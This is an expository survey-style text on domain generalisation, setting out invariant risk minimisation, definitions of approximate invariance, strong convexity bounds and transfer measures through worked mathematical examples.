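# Domain generalisation without exact invariance: what approximate invariance guarantees, and under which assumptions

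## What is domain generalisation, and why is exact invariance rarely available?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor to work on a kind of data absent from its training. For example, a developer may have labelled data from several hospitals, cameras or countries, and want one predictor that works for a new one, from which they have no data. The joint distribution of inputs and labels for each hospital, camera or country is called a *domain* (many papers write *environment*). The domains used in training are the source domains, and the unseen one is the target domain. In the related problem of domain adaptation, the developer has at least some target data.

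Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, write the source domains as $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$. The *risk* of a predictor $h$ on domain $i$ is its expected loss there,

$$L_i(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu_i}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, such as the squared error, or the cross-entropy, which is large when the predictor gives the correct label a low probability. The standard way to train is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): choose the predictor with the lowest average loss over all the source data. ERM makes no use of which example came from which domain.

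### Spurious correlations

The usual example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can reach a low training loss by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The link between animal and background is a *spurious correlation*, which helps in the training data, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in the same way elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 80% of the cows in one source domain stand in pastures, and 90% in another. The correlation is strong in both domains, but the difference in its strength is a clue that it is spurious, and the developer loses that clue by pooling the data.

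A second example from the same paper can be solved by hand. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, so $X_2$ gets a weight of 0.91 in a domain with $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.95 in a domain with $\sigma^2=20$. Prediction from $X_1$ alone has weight 1 in both. Using $X_2$ as well cuts the mean squared error in the first domain from 10 to 0.91. But if a new domain fixes $X_2$ at a million, the rule that uses both variables misses by about 900,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ alone works as before.

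*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that carefully tuned ERM matches or beats prominent domain generalisation algorithms on several standard benchmarks. But ERM fails when the new domain breaks a correlation that the predictor depends on.

### Why a stable relation should transfer

Nothing learned in one domain can transfer to another without some assumption that ties the domains together. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026), written with hospitals in mind, gives the simplest reason. If all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one differs markedly from them, we can learn little about it from the observed data, however many populations we observe.

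The most influential assumption is causal. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, suppose that the outcome arises from its direct causes $X_S$ by a fixed mechanism,

$$Y=g(X_S,\varepsilon),$$

with noise $\varepsilon$ that is independent of $X_S$ and has the same distribution in every domain. An intervention on the causes changes how often their various values occur. An intervention on an effect of $Y$ changes how that effect responds to $Y$. Neither touches the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$, so a predictor built on that distribution keeps its validity. The argument has two conditions: no intervention may act on $Y$ itself, and $X_S$ must contain all the direct causes.

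Peters and colleagues examined a real case using gene-knockout data. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in the observational data. Once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two datasets. They describe the invariance as holding "at least approximately", and a statistical test can hardly establish more, since failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

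In images, individual pixels are poor candidates for causes, so later work applied the condition to learned features $\Phi(X)$, requiring the distribution of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every domain. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes this as the standard premise of invariant prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues assume somewhat less. They require the conditional mean of $Y$ given its causes to stay fixed, but allow the noise variance to differ between domains within a finite range. According to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), invariance gives the developer a guarantee against worst-case shifts.

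### One head for every domain

A neural network splits naturally into two parts. The features $\Phi$ turn a raw input into a vector of numbers, and the *classifier head*, usually a single linear layer with parameters $\theta$, turns that vector into a prediction. With the features held fixed, the risk depends on the head alone, and $L_i(\theta)$ is a convenient shorthand. An *invariant optimal predictor* is a head $\theta^*$ that attains the minimum risk in every source domain at once:

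$$L_i(\theta^*)=\min_{\theta}L_i(\theta)\quad\text{for all } i=1,\dots,K.$$

The definition does not require equal risks. A hospital with a blurry scanner may have a much higher risk than the others, provided that no other head on the same features would have a lower risk at that hospital.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, is to search for features that make such a head possible:

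$$\min_{\Phi,\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}L_i(\theta\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\bar\theta}L_i(\bar\theta\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The problem has two levels, and the outer one is a search over features. At the inner level, each candidate set of features defines $K$ separate minimisation problems, one per domain, whose solutions must coincide. The objective includes the sum of risks because features that ignore the input can satisfy this constraint for linear heads but have no predictive value.

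Solving the lower level afresh at every training step is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They first considered the distance between the common head and each domain's own best head. But in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, as the feature carrying $X_2$ shrinks towards zero, its weight in each domain's best head grows to compensate, and the distance jumps exactly when the features become invariant. A penalty based on the *gradient* $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ works better. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the risk, one for each parameter of the head, and it points in the direction in which the risk rises fastest. For a convex (bowl-shaped) risk, it is zero precisely at a minimum, so its size indicates how far a head is from optimal without requiring the optimal head to be computed.

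One loophole remained. Shrinking the features while enlarging the head by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing the head at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ becomes the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[L_i(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,L_i(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

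The penalty measures whether multiplying all outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in domain $i$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues use a version with a full vector $\theta$ of head parameters on fixed features, $\frac1K\sum_i L_i(\theta)+\lambda\frac1K\sum_i\|\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)\|_2^2$. This version fits the theory of approximate invariance more directly.

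Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in both source domains, then reversed the correlation between colour and label in the target. ERM scored 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the target. IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%, where the best possible invariant rule would score 75% on each. The model trained with IRMv1 did not achieve exact invariance, even though the task was built to contain it.

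### Curvature

The bounds for nearly invariant predictors also use second derivatives. The *Hessian* of $L_i$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the risk, or how quickly the gradient changes as the head changes. Two domains may share the same best head but have different Hessians, so the same small step away from that head may barely increase the risk in one domain and increase it a great deal in the other.

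A risk is *strongly convex* if its curvature is at least some constant $\nu>0$ in every direction. Around the minimiser $\theta_i^*$ this gives

$$L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i^*)\ \ge\ \frac{\nu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_i^*\|^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the *excess risk*, the amount by which a head's risk exceeds the lowest attainable on that domain. A head with excess risk $\delta$ must therefore lie within $\sqrt{2\delta/\nu}$ of the best head. Without strong convexity, two heads with almost the same source risk could be far apart and behave very differently in a new domain. Chen and colleagues note that cross-entropy and squared error are strongly convex once training adds an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared norm of the parameters. This holds for a linear head on fixed features, but not for a deep network as a whole.

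### Why exact invariance fails

Exact invariance requires a single $\theta$ with $\nabla L_i(\theta)=0$ in all $K$ domains. If the head has $d$ parameters, that makes $Kd$ equations for $d$ unknowns. With two domains and 512 parameters there are 1,024 equations, and a common solution exists only if something makes the two domains' equations agree, which ordinary training does not do. Chen and colleagues say that invariant optimal predictors "generally do not exist" unless the features are trained or post-processed to make them exist. In their experiments that need such a predictor, they first transform the features with a separate algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) make a similar claim about a related property in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, saying that no features transfer perfectly in practice.

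More source domains make the requirement harder to meet. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the space of invariant features can only shrink as the number of domains grows, and that it may lose information shared by several domains but not all. A prediction head can also be too simple to represent a relationship that holds in every domain. If $Y=X^2$ and domains differ in the variance of $X$, the only invariant linear rule predicts zero, although $X$ determines $Y$ completely.

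Even when invariance holds exactly in the underlying distributions, it does not hold exactly in finite samples. Take two identical domains, each with 1,000 examples of an outcome whose standard deviation is 1. The best constant prediction under squared error is the sample mean, and the two sample means will typically differ by about 0.045, so the two empirical risks have different minimisers. This difference shrinks as the samples grow. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) therefore replaces exact invariance with the requirement that gradients be no larger than some $\epsilon$. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that finite samples also explained their imperfect result on the coloured digits, where extreme outputs were too rare for good estimates.

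Unobserved causes do not recede. Let $C$ be the observed causes of $Y$ and $U$ the unobserved ones. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write the relation that a predictor can learn in domain $i$ as

$$P_i(Y\mid C)=\int P(Y\mid C,U)\,P_i(U\mid C)\,dU .$$

The first factor under the integral is the causal mechanism, which is the same in every domain. The second factor can vary with the domain, and when it does, so does the left-hand side. In the running example, $Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise}$ and $C_1$ is hidden. If the mean of $C_1$ shifts by some amount, the best prediction from $C_2$ shifts by the same amount. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) points out that an intervention on a hidden cause is equivalent, for an observer who cannot see that cause, to an intervention on the outcome itself. The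 causal argument excluded interventions on the outcome.

The problem is worse when the hidden variable also influences the inputs, which makes it a confounder. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate domains in which $Y$ rises with $X$ inside every domain, but a regression on the pooled data finds that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. IRM gave a similar result. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) identifies special arrangements of hidden variables under which the observed causes still suffice for some invariance, but Reddy and colleagues report that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks. Images tend to be less affected. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to human labels, which are consistent across images, whereas tables often lack relevant variables.

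Label noise can break invariance, but only if it differs between domains. The coloured digits had 25% of their labels flipped in every domain, so the noise did no harm. Suppose instead that the features give a true probability $q$ of the positive label, and labellers in domain $i$ flip labels at rate $\rho_i$. The observed probability is then $\rho_i+(1-2\rho_i)q$. For $q=0.9$, that is 0.86 at a flip rate of 5% and 0.70 at 25%. The more likely label is the same in both domains, so the yes-or-no decision is too, but the head that minimises cross-entropy differs between them.

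Chest X-rays show how large such differences can be. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained models on large public datasets from different institutions and concluded that the labels shift more than the images do. Their most direct evidence comes from images that other groups had relabelled, where only the labels differ. Agreement with the original positive labels was generally poor, and for pneumonia the F1 score, on which 100% means perfect agreement, was as low as 10%. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) reports that label noise and domain shift look alike in both features and loss values, so a developer may not notice the problem.

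Exact invariance can fail by only a small amount. Take Zuo and Wang's outcome in two source domains where the hidden cause has mean 0 and mean 0.1, and predict $C_2+b$ for some constant $b$. The best $b$ is 0 in one domain and 0.1 in the other, so no invariant optimal predictor exists. Setting $b=0.05$ gives an excess risk of 0.0025 in each domain, on top of an unavoidable risk of 2. Theorems that assume an invariant optimal predictor do not cover this predictor, although it is nearly optimal in both domains. But in a third domain, where the hidden cause has mean 4, its excess risk is above 15. So what can approximate invariance in the source domains guarantee about the target, and under which assumptions about the target?

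## How can "nearly invariant" be defined and measured?

At the compromise value $b=0.05$, the rule $C_2+b$ was nearly optimal in both source domains. Papers on domain generalisation measure this nearness in at least five ways: by gradients, differences between gradients, risks, excess risks, and the conditional distribution of the label. A predictor can be exactly invariant by one measure and far from invariant by another, so a theorem about "nearly invariant" predictors is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

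### Five definitions

Parulekar and colleagues call features $\epsilon$-approximately invariant if there is one head $\theta$ with

$$\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|_2\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all } i.$$

Chen and colleagues assume the same thing in the form $\min_\theta\max_i\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|_2\le g$. The developer chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$, whereas $g$ depends on the features and the source domains. Some finite $g$ exists for any finite set of smooth risks, so the assumption is informative only when $g$ is small. Below, "approximate invariance" without qualification means this condition. In the example, the risk in a domain where the hidden cause has mean $m$ is $2+(b-m)^2$, with derivative $2(b-m)$. At $b=0.05$ the derivatives are 0.1 and −0.1, so the condition holds with $\epsilon=0.1$.

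Other methods compare risks. V-REx, from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}L_i(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1(\theta),\dots,L_K(\theta)\big).$$

With a large $\beta$, training may raise the risk in the easiest domain to match the others. Even so, equal risks can identify a causal relation. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear models in which interventions fix the inputs at chosen values, the data include all the causes of $Y$, and the noise in $Y$ is the same everywhere. The risk of a wrong rule is then a quadratic function of the value at which an intervention fixes an input. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so three different values for each input rule out every wrong rule. Some papers, such as *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), go further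 and define an invariant predictor as one with equal risks across domains, which is different from the invariant optimal predictor.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, penalise the variance of the gradients,

$$V(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\overline{\nabla L}(\theta)\big\|_2^2,$$

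where $\overline{\nabla L}$ is the average gradient over the domains. An identity connects this to the size of the gradients:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|_2^2=\big\|\overline{\nabla L}(\theta)\big\|_2^2+V(\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the IRMv1 penalty in the form that Chen and colleagues use. Gradients that are all small are therefore nearly equal. The converse holds only where their average is small, as it is at the minimum of the average risk. Gradient matching depends on the ordinary ERM loss to reduce the average gradient.

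Koyama and Yamaguchi give an example in which the difference matters. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ and $X_2=eY+\text{noise}$, where both noises have variance 1 and the number $e$ varies by domain. The only head with the same gradient in every domain is $(2,0)$, which predicts $2X_1$. Its gradient is $(2,0)$ and its risk is 2 for every $e$. But the rule we want is $X_1$, with risk 1, and its gradient $(0,-2e)$ differs between domains because $X_2$ could still improve the prediction in each of them. Koyama and Yamaguchi's algorithm corrects this by taking a gradient step after the matching, and a step of size one half leads from $2X_1$ to $X_1$.

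The fourth measure is the excess risk, which is the risk in a domain minus the lowest risk attainable there. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) calls it regret. The subtraction removes noise that no head could predict. Under this measure, near-invariance means that the excess risks differ little between domains. The transfer measure in the next section compares source and target in the same way. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) shows that the noisiest domain can dominate a method that minimises the largest mean squared error. It also shows that noise levels do not affect a method that minimises the largest excess risk, provided the model can represent the best predictor in each domain. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) makes the same case for medical and social trials run at several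 sites.

The fifth is closest to the causal argument: the distribution $P_i(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ should be nearly the same in every domain. It fails when the domain affects the label directly, a case that *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) treats as a separate problem. Koyama and Yamaguchi measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. Under cross-entropy, and with a head flexible enough to represent any conditional distribution, this divergence is an excess risk:

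$$L_i(q)-\min_{\bar q}L_i(\bar q)=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i(Y\mid\Phi)\,\|\,q(Y\mid\Phi)\big)\Big].$$

In the earlier example, labellers turned a true probability of 0.9 into 0.86 in one domain and 0.70 in another. A head that predicts the midpoint, 0.78, has an excess risk of about 0.021 in the first domain and 0.017 in the second.

With a linear head, the connection is weaker because the head's gradient contains only averages over the domain, and different conditional distributions can produce the same averages. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) calls this a fundamental flaw of IRM, since the IRMv1 condition can hold without any stable relation between features and label. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes equal heads, equal risks and equal gradients as stand-ins for the conditional distribution, which is hard to check directly.

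### From a small gradient to a small excess risk

Strong convexity turns a bound on the gradient into a bound on the excess risk. Let $\theta_i^*$ be the best head for domain $i$, let $r=\|\theta-\theta_i^*\|$, and suppose that $\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|\le\epsilon$. If the curvature is at least $\nu$ in every direction, then

$$L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i^*)\ \le\ \nabla L_i(\theta)\cdot(\theta-\theta_i^*)-\frac{\nu}{2}r^2\ \le\ \epsilon r-\frac{\nu}{2}r^2 .$$

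The last expression is largest at $r=\epsilon/\nu$, where it equals $\epsilon^2/(2\nu)$. The excess risk is also at least $\nu r^2/2$, so $\nu r^2\le\epsilon r$. Together,

$$\|\theta-\theta_i^*\|\le\frac{\epsilon}{\nu}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i^*)\le\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\nu}.$$

The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves the second inequality, a standard lemma in optimisation. In the running example, $\nu=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, so the bounds are 0.05 on the distance and 0.0025 on the excess risk, which are also the exact values. The distance bound also implies that the best heads of any two source domains lie within $2\epsilon/\nu$ of each other.

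The constant $\nu$ cannot be left out. A gradient of 0.1 on a quadratic risk means an excess risk of 0.005 if the curvature is 1, but 0.5 if the curvature is 0.01. Converting excess risk back to a gradient requires an upper limit $B$ on the curvature, in which case a head with excess risk $\delta$ has a gradient of at most $\sqrt{2B\delta}$. Small gradients and small excess risks are then equivalent up to constants, though the bounds are loose if $B$ is much larger than $\nu$.

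Strong convexity fails for most machine-learning models, as *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) points out, and even for linear regression when some features are redundant. The usual substitute is to assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the excess risk by $\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|^2/(2\mu)$ for some $\mu>0$. Linear regression satisfies it, with $\mu$ equal to the smallest nonzero curvature. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves that strong convexity implies this inequality, and that the inequality implies that the risk grows at least quadratically with distance from the set of minimisers. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016) derives a bound on the distance to the nearest minimiser.

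That is good enough for optimisation, but less so for domain generalisation. If a feature is zero in every source image, its weight does not affect any source risk or gradient, so a head that gives it a weight of a million can still be a minimiser in every source domain. This head fails in a target domain where the feature is active. Strong convexity rules out this case because it allows only one minimiser per domain.

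### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ even in the simplest prediction problem, where a constant $b$ predicts the outcome without informative features. If the outcome has mean $m_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in domain $i$, the risk is $\sigma_i^2+(b-m_i)^2$, the gradient is $2(b-m_i)$ and the excess risk is $(b-m_i)^2$. The table gives the values at $b=0$ for four pairs of domains.

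| Outcome in the two domains | Risks | Gradients | Excess risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means −1 and 1, both variances 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and −2 | 1 and 1 |
| Both means 0, variances 1 and 9 | 1 and 9 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Means 0 and 2, variances 5 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 0 and −4 | 0 and 4 |
| Both means 1, both variances 1 | 2 and 2 | −2 and −2 | 1 and 1 |

With means of −1 and 1, the risks and excess risks are equal, but the best prediction differs between the domains, and no constant prediction brings both gradients below 2 in absolute value. With variances of 1 and 9, the prediction is optimal in both domains although the risks are far apart. The conditional distribution also differs, so domains can share an optimal head without sharing a conditional distribution. With means of 0 and 2, the risks happen to be equal only because extra noise in one domain offsets the error in the other. If the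 two domains are identical, every measure of agreement is perfect for every prediction, good or bad.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx performs poorly when the noise differs between domains, and that IRM then has the advantage. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) explains why by expanding both penalties in powers of the weight on a feature. The V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the risks, contains the covariance between a domain's baseline loss and the strength of the feature's association with the label in that domain. If the feature is more useful in the noisier domain, using it lowers the V-REx penalty, whether or not the association is stable. The IRMv1 penalty contains no baseline losses.

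Even without such noise, it is hard to say how close the risks should be. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two source domains and three classifiers. The first classifier has errors of 1% and 4% in the source domains and 49% in the target. The second uses only the causes of the label and has an error of 20% in every domain. The third uses an effect of the label whose mechanism is stable, and has errors of 3% and 5% in the source domains and 4% in the target. The gap between the source errors is three percentage points for the first classifier and two for the third, which is hardly a basis for choosing between them. Requiring exactly equal risks would select the second classifier, with its 20% error.

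### The scale of the features

A predictor can meet a bound on the gradient through rescaling alone, which IRMv1 prevents by fixing the head at 1. Multiplying the features by $c$ and dividing the head by $c$ leaves the predictions unchanged, but by the chain rule it multiplies the gradient by $c$ and the Hessian by $c^2$. For example, suppose the constant prediction for the domains with means −1 and 1 is written as $c\theta$. At $\theta=0$, the gradients are 2 and −2 when $c=1$, but 0.02 and −0.02 when $c=0.01$. The predictor outputs zero and has an excess risk of 1 in each domain in both cases, yet it meets a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.1$ only when $c=0.01$.

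The distance between the domains' best heads has the opposite fault. Arjovsky and colleagues observed that it approaches zero as the spurious feature grows, because the heads then need only a small weight on that feature.

Dividing by the curvature solves the problem if the curvature comes from the data, because $g$ and $\sqrt\nu$ then both scale by $c$ and the ratio $g/\sqrt\nu$ does not change. In the example, $\nu$ drops from 2 to 0.0002, but the bound $g^2/(2\nu)$ equals 1 at both scales, as it should.

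But Chen and colleagues obtain strong convexity from an L2 penalty, whose curvature does not depend on the features. Suppose we add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ with $\lambda=0.01$ to each risk, which doesn't change the gradients at $\theta=0$. The bound is $4/4.02$, or about 0.995, at $c=1$, but it falls to $0.0004/0.0204$, or about 0.02, at $c=0.01$, even though the predictor's outputs are the same. The bound is still correct, but it applies to the penalised risk. At $c=0.01$, predicting an outcome of 1 takes a weight of 100, and the penalty on that weight adds 50 to the risk. The best penalised head for either domain therefore predicts only about 0.02 in the right direction, and a prediction of zero is nearly as good. So a small $g$ may mean only that the penalty stops the head from adapting to any domain.

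Fixing the head removes what *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) calls the "scaling ambiguity", but the IRMv1 gradient still depends on the size of the predictor as a whole. For a linear predictor with weights $\Phi$, where the best weights in domain $i$ are $W_i$ and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) derives the gradient

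$$2(\Phi-W_i)\cdot\Phi .$$

The IRMv1 gradient shrinks to zero as $\Phi$ does, so any predictor with small enough $\Phi$ counts as nearly invariant by this measure. The gradient is also zero whenever $\Phi-W_i$ is orthogonal to $\Phi$. For example, with $W_i=(2,0)$ and $\Phi=(1,1)$, the gradient is zero but the excess risk is 2.

Parulekar and colleagues put an upper bound on the size of the features, which prevents magnification but not shrinkage. They also change coordinates so that the head becomes $(1,0,\dots,0)$, and state that the tolerance $\epsilon$ stays the same. The change does not affect exact invariance, but a positive $\epsilon$ generally stays the same only if the change preserves lengths, which theirs does only if the original head has length 1.

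One measure of near-invariance is $\frac12\nabla L_i(\theta)^\top H_i^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the data risk and must be invertible. Invertible linear changes of the features do not affect it, and for squared error it equals the excess risk exactly. A developer can also compute the excess risk directly by fitting a separate head to each source domain and comparing its risk with the shared head's on fresh data. For a linear head on fixed features, this takes little compute.

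### Sampling error

All these quantities are expectations, which a developer can only estimate. In the constant-prediction problem with variance 1, the estimated gradient from $n$ examples has a standard error of $2/\sqrt n$. That is 0.06 for 1,000 examples and 0.29 for 49, so 49 examples are too few to tell whether a domain meets a tolerance of 0.1. Squaring the estimated gradients makes the problem worse because their errors no longer cancel, so the average squared estimate is positive even when every true gradient is zero. Koyama and Yamaguchi had to compute their penalty on the full dataset at every step because they could not train a good predictor with smaller batches.

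The difficulty grows when the same data are spread over more domains. Lin and colleagues show that for a fixed total of $n$ examples, the noise in the V-REx penalty grows with the square of the number of domains, while the signal from a spurious feature grows only linearly. Once the number of domains is on the order of $\sqrt n$, V-REx can select the spurious feature with probability at least one quarter. They also took the 50,000 coloured digit images, originally in two domains, and split them into 1,024 domains of about 49 images each. Target accuracy was 50.4% for IRMv1 and 51.7% for V-REx, compared with 50% for guessing.

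Their alternative reverses the comparison. If the label is independent of the domain given the features, knowing the label as well as the features does not help to predict the domain. They therefore train one model to predict the domain, for instance a date, from the features alone and another to predict it from the features and the label, and penalise the difference between their errors. Each class contains many examples even when each domain has few. The method reached 67.2% on the same 1,024 domains.

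## What does the transfer measure bound, and for which unseen domains?

The definitions of near-invariance so far all compare source domains with one another. A guarantee about a new domain also needs a link between source risk and target risk. Zhang and colleagues build this link from the developer's position. A developer without target data has no basis for choosing between two predictors that do equally well on the source data, so a useful condition has to cover both.

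### Transferability

Let $S$ be a source domain, $T$ a target domain and $\mathcal H$ a class of predictors. A predictor $h$ has risk $L_S(h)$ on the source and $L_T(h)$ on the target, and the lowest risks in the class are $L_S^*$ and $L_T^*$. The excess risks of $h$ are $\mathcal E_S(h)=L_S(h)-L_S^*$ and $\mathcal E_T(h)=L_T(h)-L_T^*$. Then $S$ is $(\delta_S,\delta_T)$-*transferable* to $T$ if every predictor in $\mathcal H$ with source excess risk at most $\delta_S$ has target excess risk at most $\delta_T$.

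The *one-sided transfer measure* turns this into a single number for a set $\Gamma$ of predictors:

$$\tau_\Gamma(S\,\|\,T)=\sup_{h\in\Gamma}\big[\mathcal E_T(h)-\mathcal E_S(h)\big].$$

Usually $\Gamma$ is the set of predictors with source excess risk at most $\delta_S$. Every predictor in $\Gamma$ then has target excess risk at most $\delta_S+\tau_\Gamma(S\|T)$. The *symmetric* transfer measure is the larger of $\tau_\Gamma(S\|T)$ and $\tau_\Gamma(T\|S)$. The *realizable* transfer measure, $\sup_{h\in\Gamma}|L_S(h)-L_T(h)|$, uses raw risks and equals the symmetric measure when both minimum risks are zero.

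Rearranging the definition gives the target error bound. For every $h$ in $\Gamma$,

$$L_T(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+L_T^*-L_S^*+\tau_\Gamma(S\,\|\,T).$$

In the running example, let the hidden cause have mean 0 in the source and mean 4 in the target, and let $\Gamma$ contain the rules $C_2+b$ with $|b|\le 0.05$. The difference in excess risks is $(b-4)^2-b^2=16-8b$, so the transfer measure is 16.4.

Zhang and colleagues take the minimum risks over $\Gamma$, not over the whole class. In the example, the best target rule in $\Gamma$ is $b=0.05$, whose target risk is 15.6 higher than that of the best rule in the class. Measured against $b=0.05$, the transfer measure drops to 0.8. The target error bound remains correct because $L_T^*$ rises by 15.6, but a small transfer measure no longer implies a good predictor. Their proof that transferability and the transfer measure are equivalent excludes such cases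 by assuming that $\Gamma$ reaches the lowest target risk in the class. Below, minima are over the whole class unless stated otherwise.

In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) trace the raw-risk version of the transfer measure to work from 2012. They trace the version with excess risks near the source optimum to their own 2019 paper, which they say Zhang and colleagues later rediscovered. They work with the *weak modulus of transfer*, the largest target excess risk among predictors with source excess risk at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the modulus approaches the worst target excess risk among the best source predictors. If one classifier uses an object's shape and another uses the background, and both attain the lowest source risk, this limit can stay high however much source data the developer collects.

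### Comparison with distances between distributions

Two very different domains can have a small transfer measure. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. In the source, 10% of inputs are on the left and 90% on the right, spread evenly within each half. The target reverses these proportions. Each classifier predicts 1 to the left of some threshold and −1 to the right, so a threshold at zero makes no errors in either domain. Moving the threshold left by a small distance $t$ gives an error rate of $0.1t$ in the source and $0.9t$ in the target, a difference of $0.8t$. Over all thresholds within 0.01 of zero, the transfer measure is 0.008.

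However, that set of thresholds leaves out some near-optimal source predictors. A source tolerance of 0.01 allows thresholds as far left as −0.1, where the target error is 0.09. The source has few inputs on the left, so mistakes there add little to the source error and nine times as much to the target error.

The *total variation* distance between two domains is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In this example it is 0.8. (Zhang and colleagues omit the customary factor of ½, which doubles the number.) A classifier's error rate is the probability of an event, so it cannot differ between two domains by more than their total variation. Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse, that if $\Gamma$ contains every binary classifier, the total variation is at most twice the realizable transfer measure. Their proof lets a classifier abstain and counts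 abstention as an error. Without abstention, the converse fails. For example, if all labels are coin flips, every classifier has an error rate of 50% in both domains, however much the inputs differ.

An older bound from domain adaptation uses the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-*divergence*, which is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers disagree. This divergence compares only the inputs, so the bound needs another term for the labels, which is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can attain. This term can be large when label proportions differ between domains. In PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the total variation distance between the label proportions of photographs and sketches is 0.37.

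Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as this one. The proof relies on the minimum risks cancelling:

$$L_T^*-L_S^*+\tau_\Gamma(S\,\|\,T)=\sup_{h\in\Gamma}\big[L_T(h)-L_S(h)\big].$$

Any constant that bounds the difference in risk for every predictor in $\Gamma$ must be at least this large. For thresholds within 0.01 of zero, the older bound adds 0.8 to the source error, whereas the transfer bound adds 0.008. But over all thresholds the transfer bound also adds 0.8, so the improvement comes entirely from considering only thresholds near the optimum.

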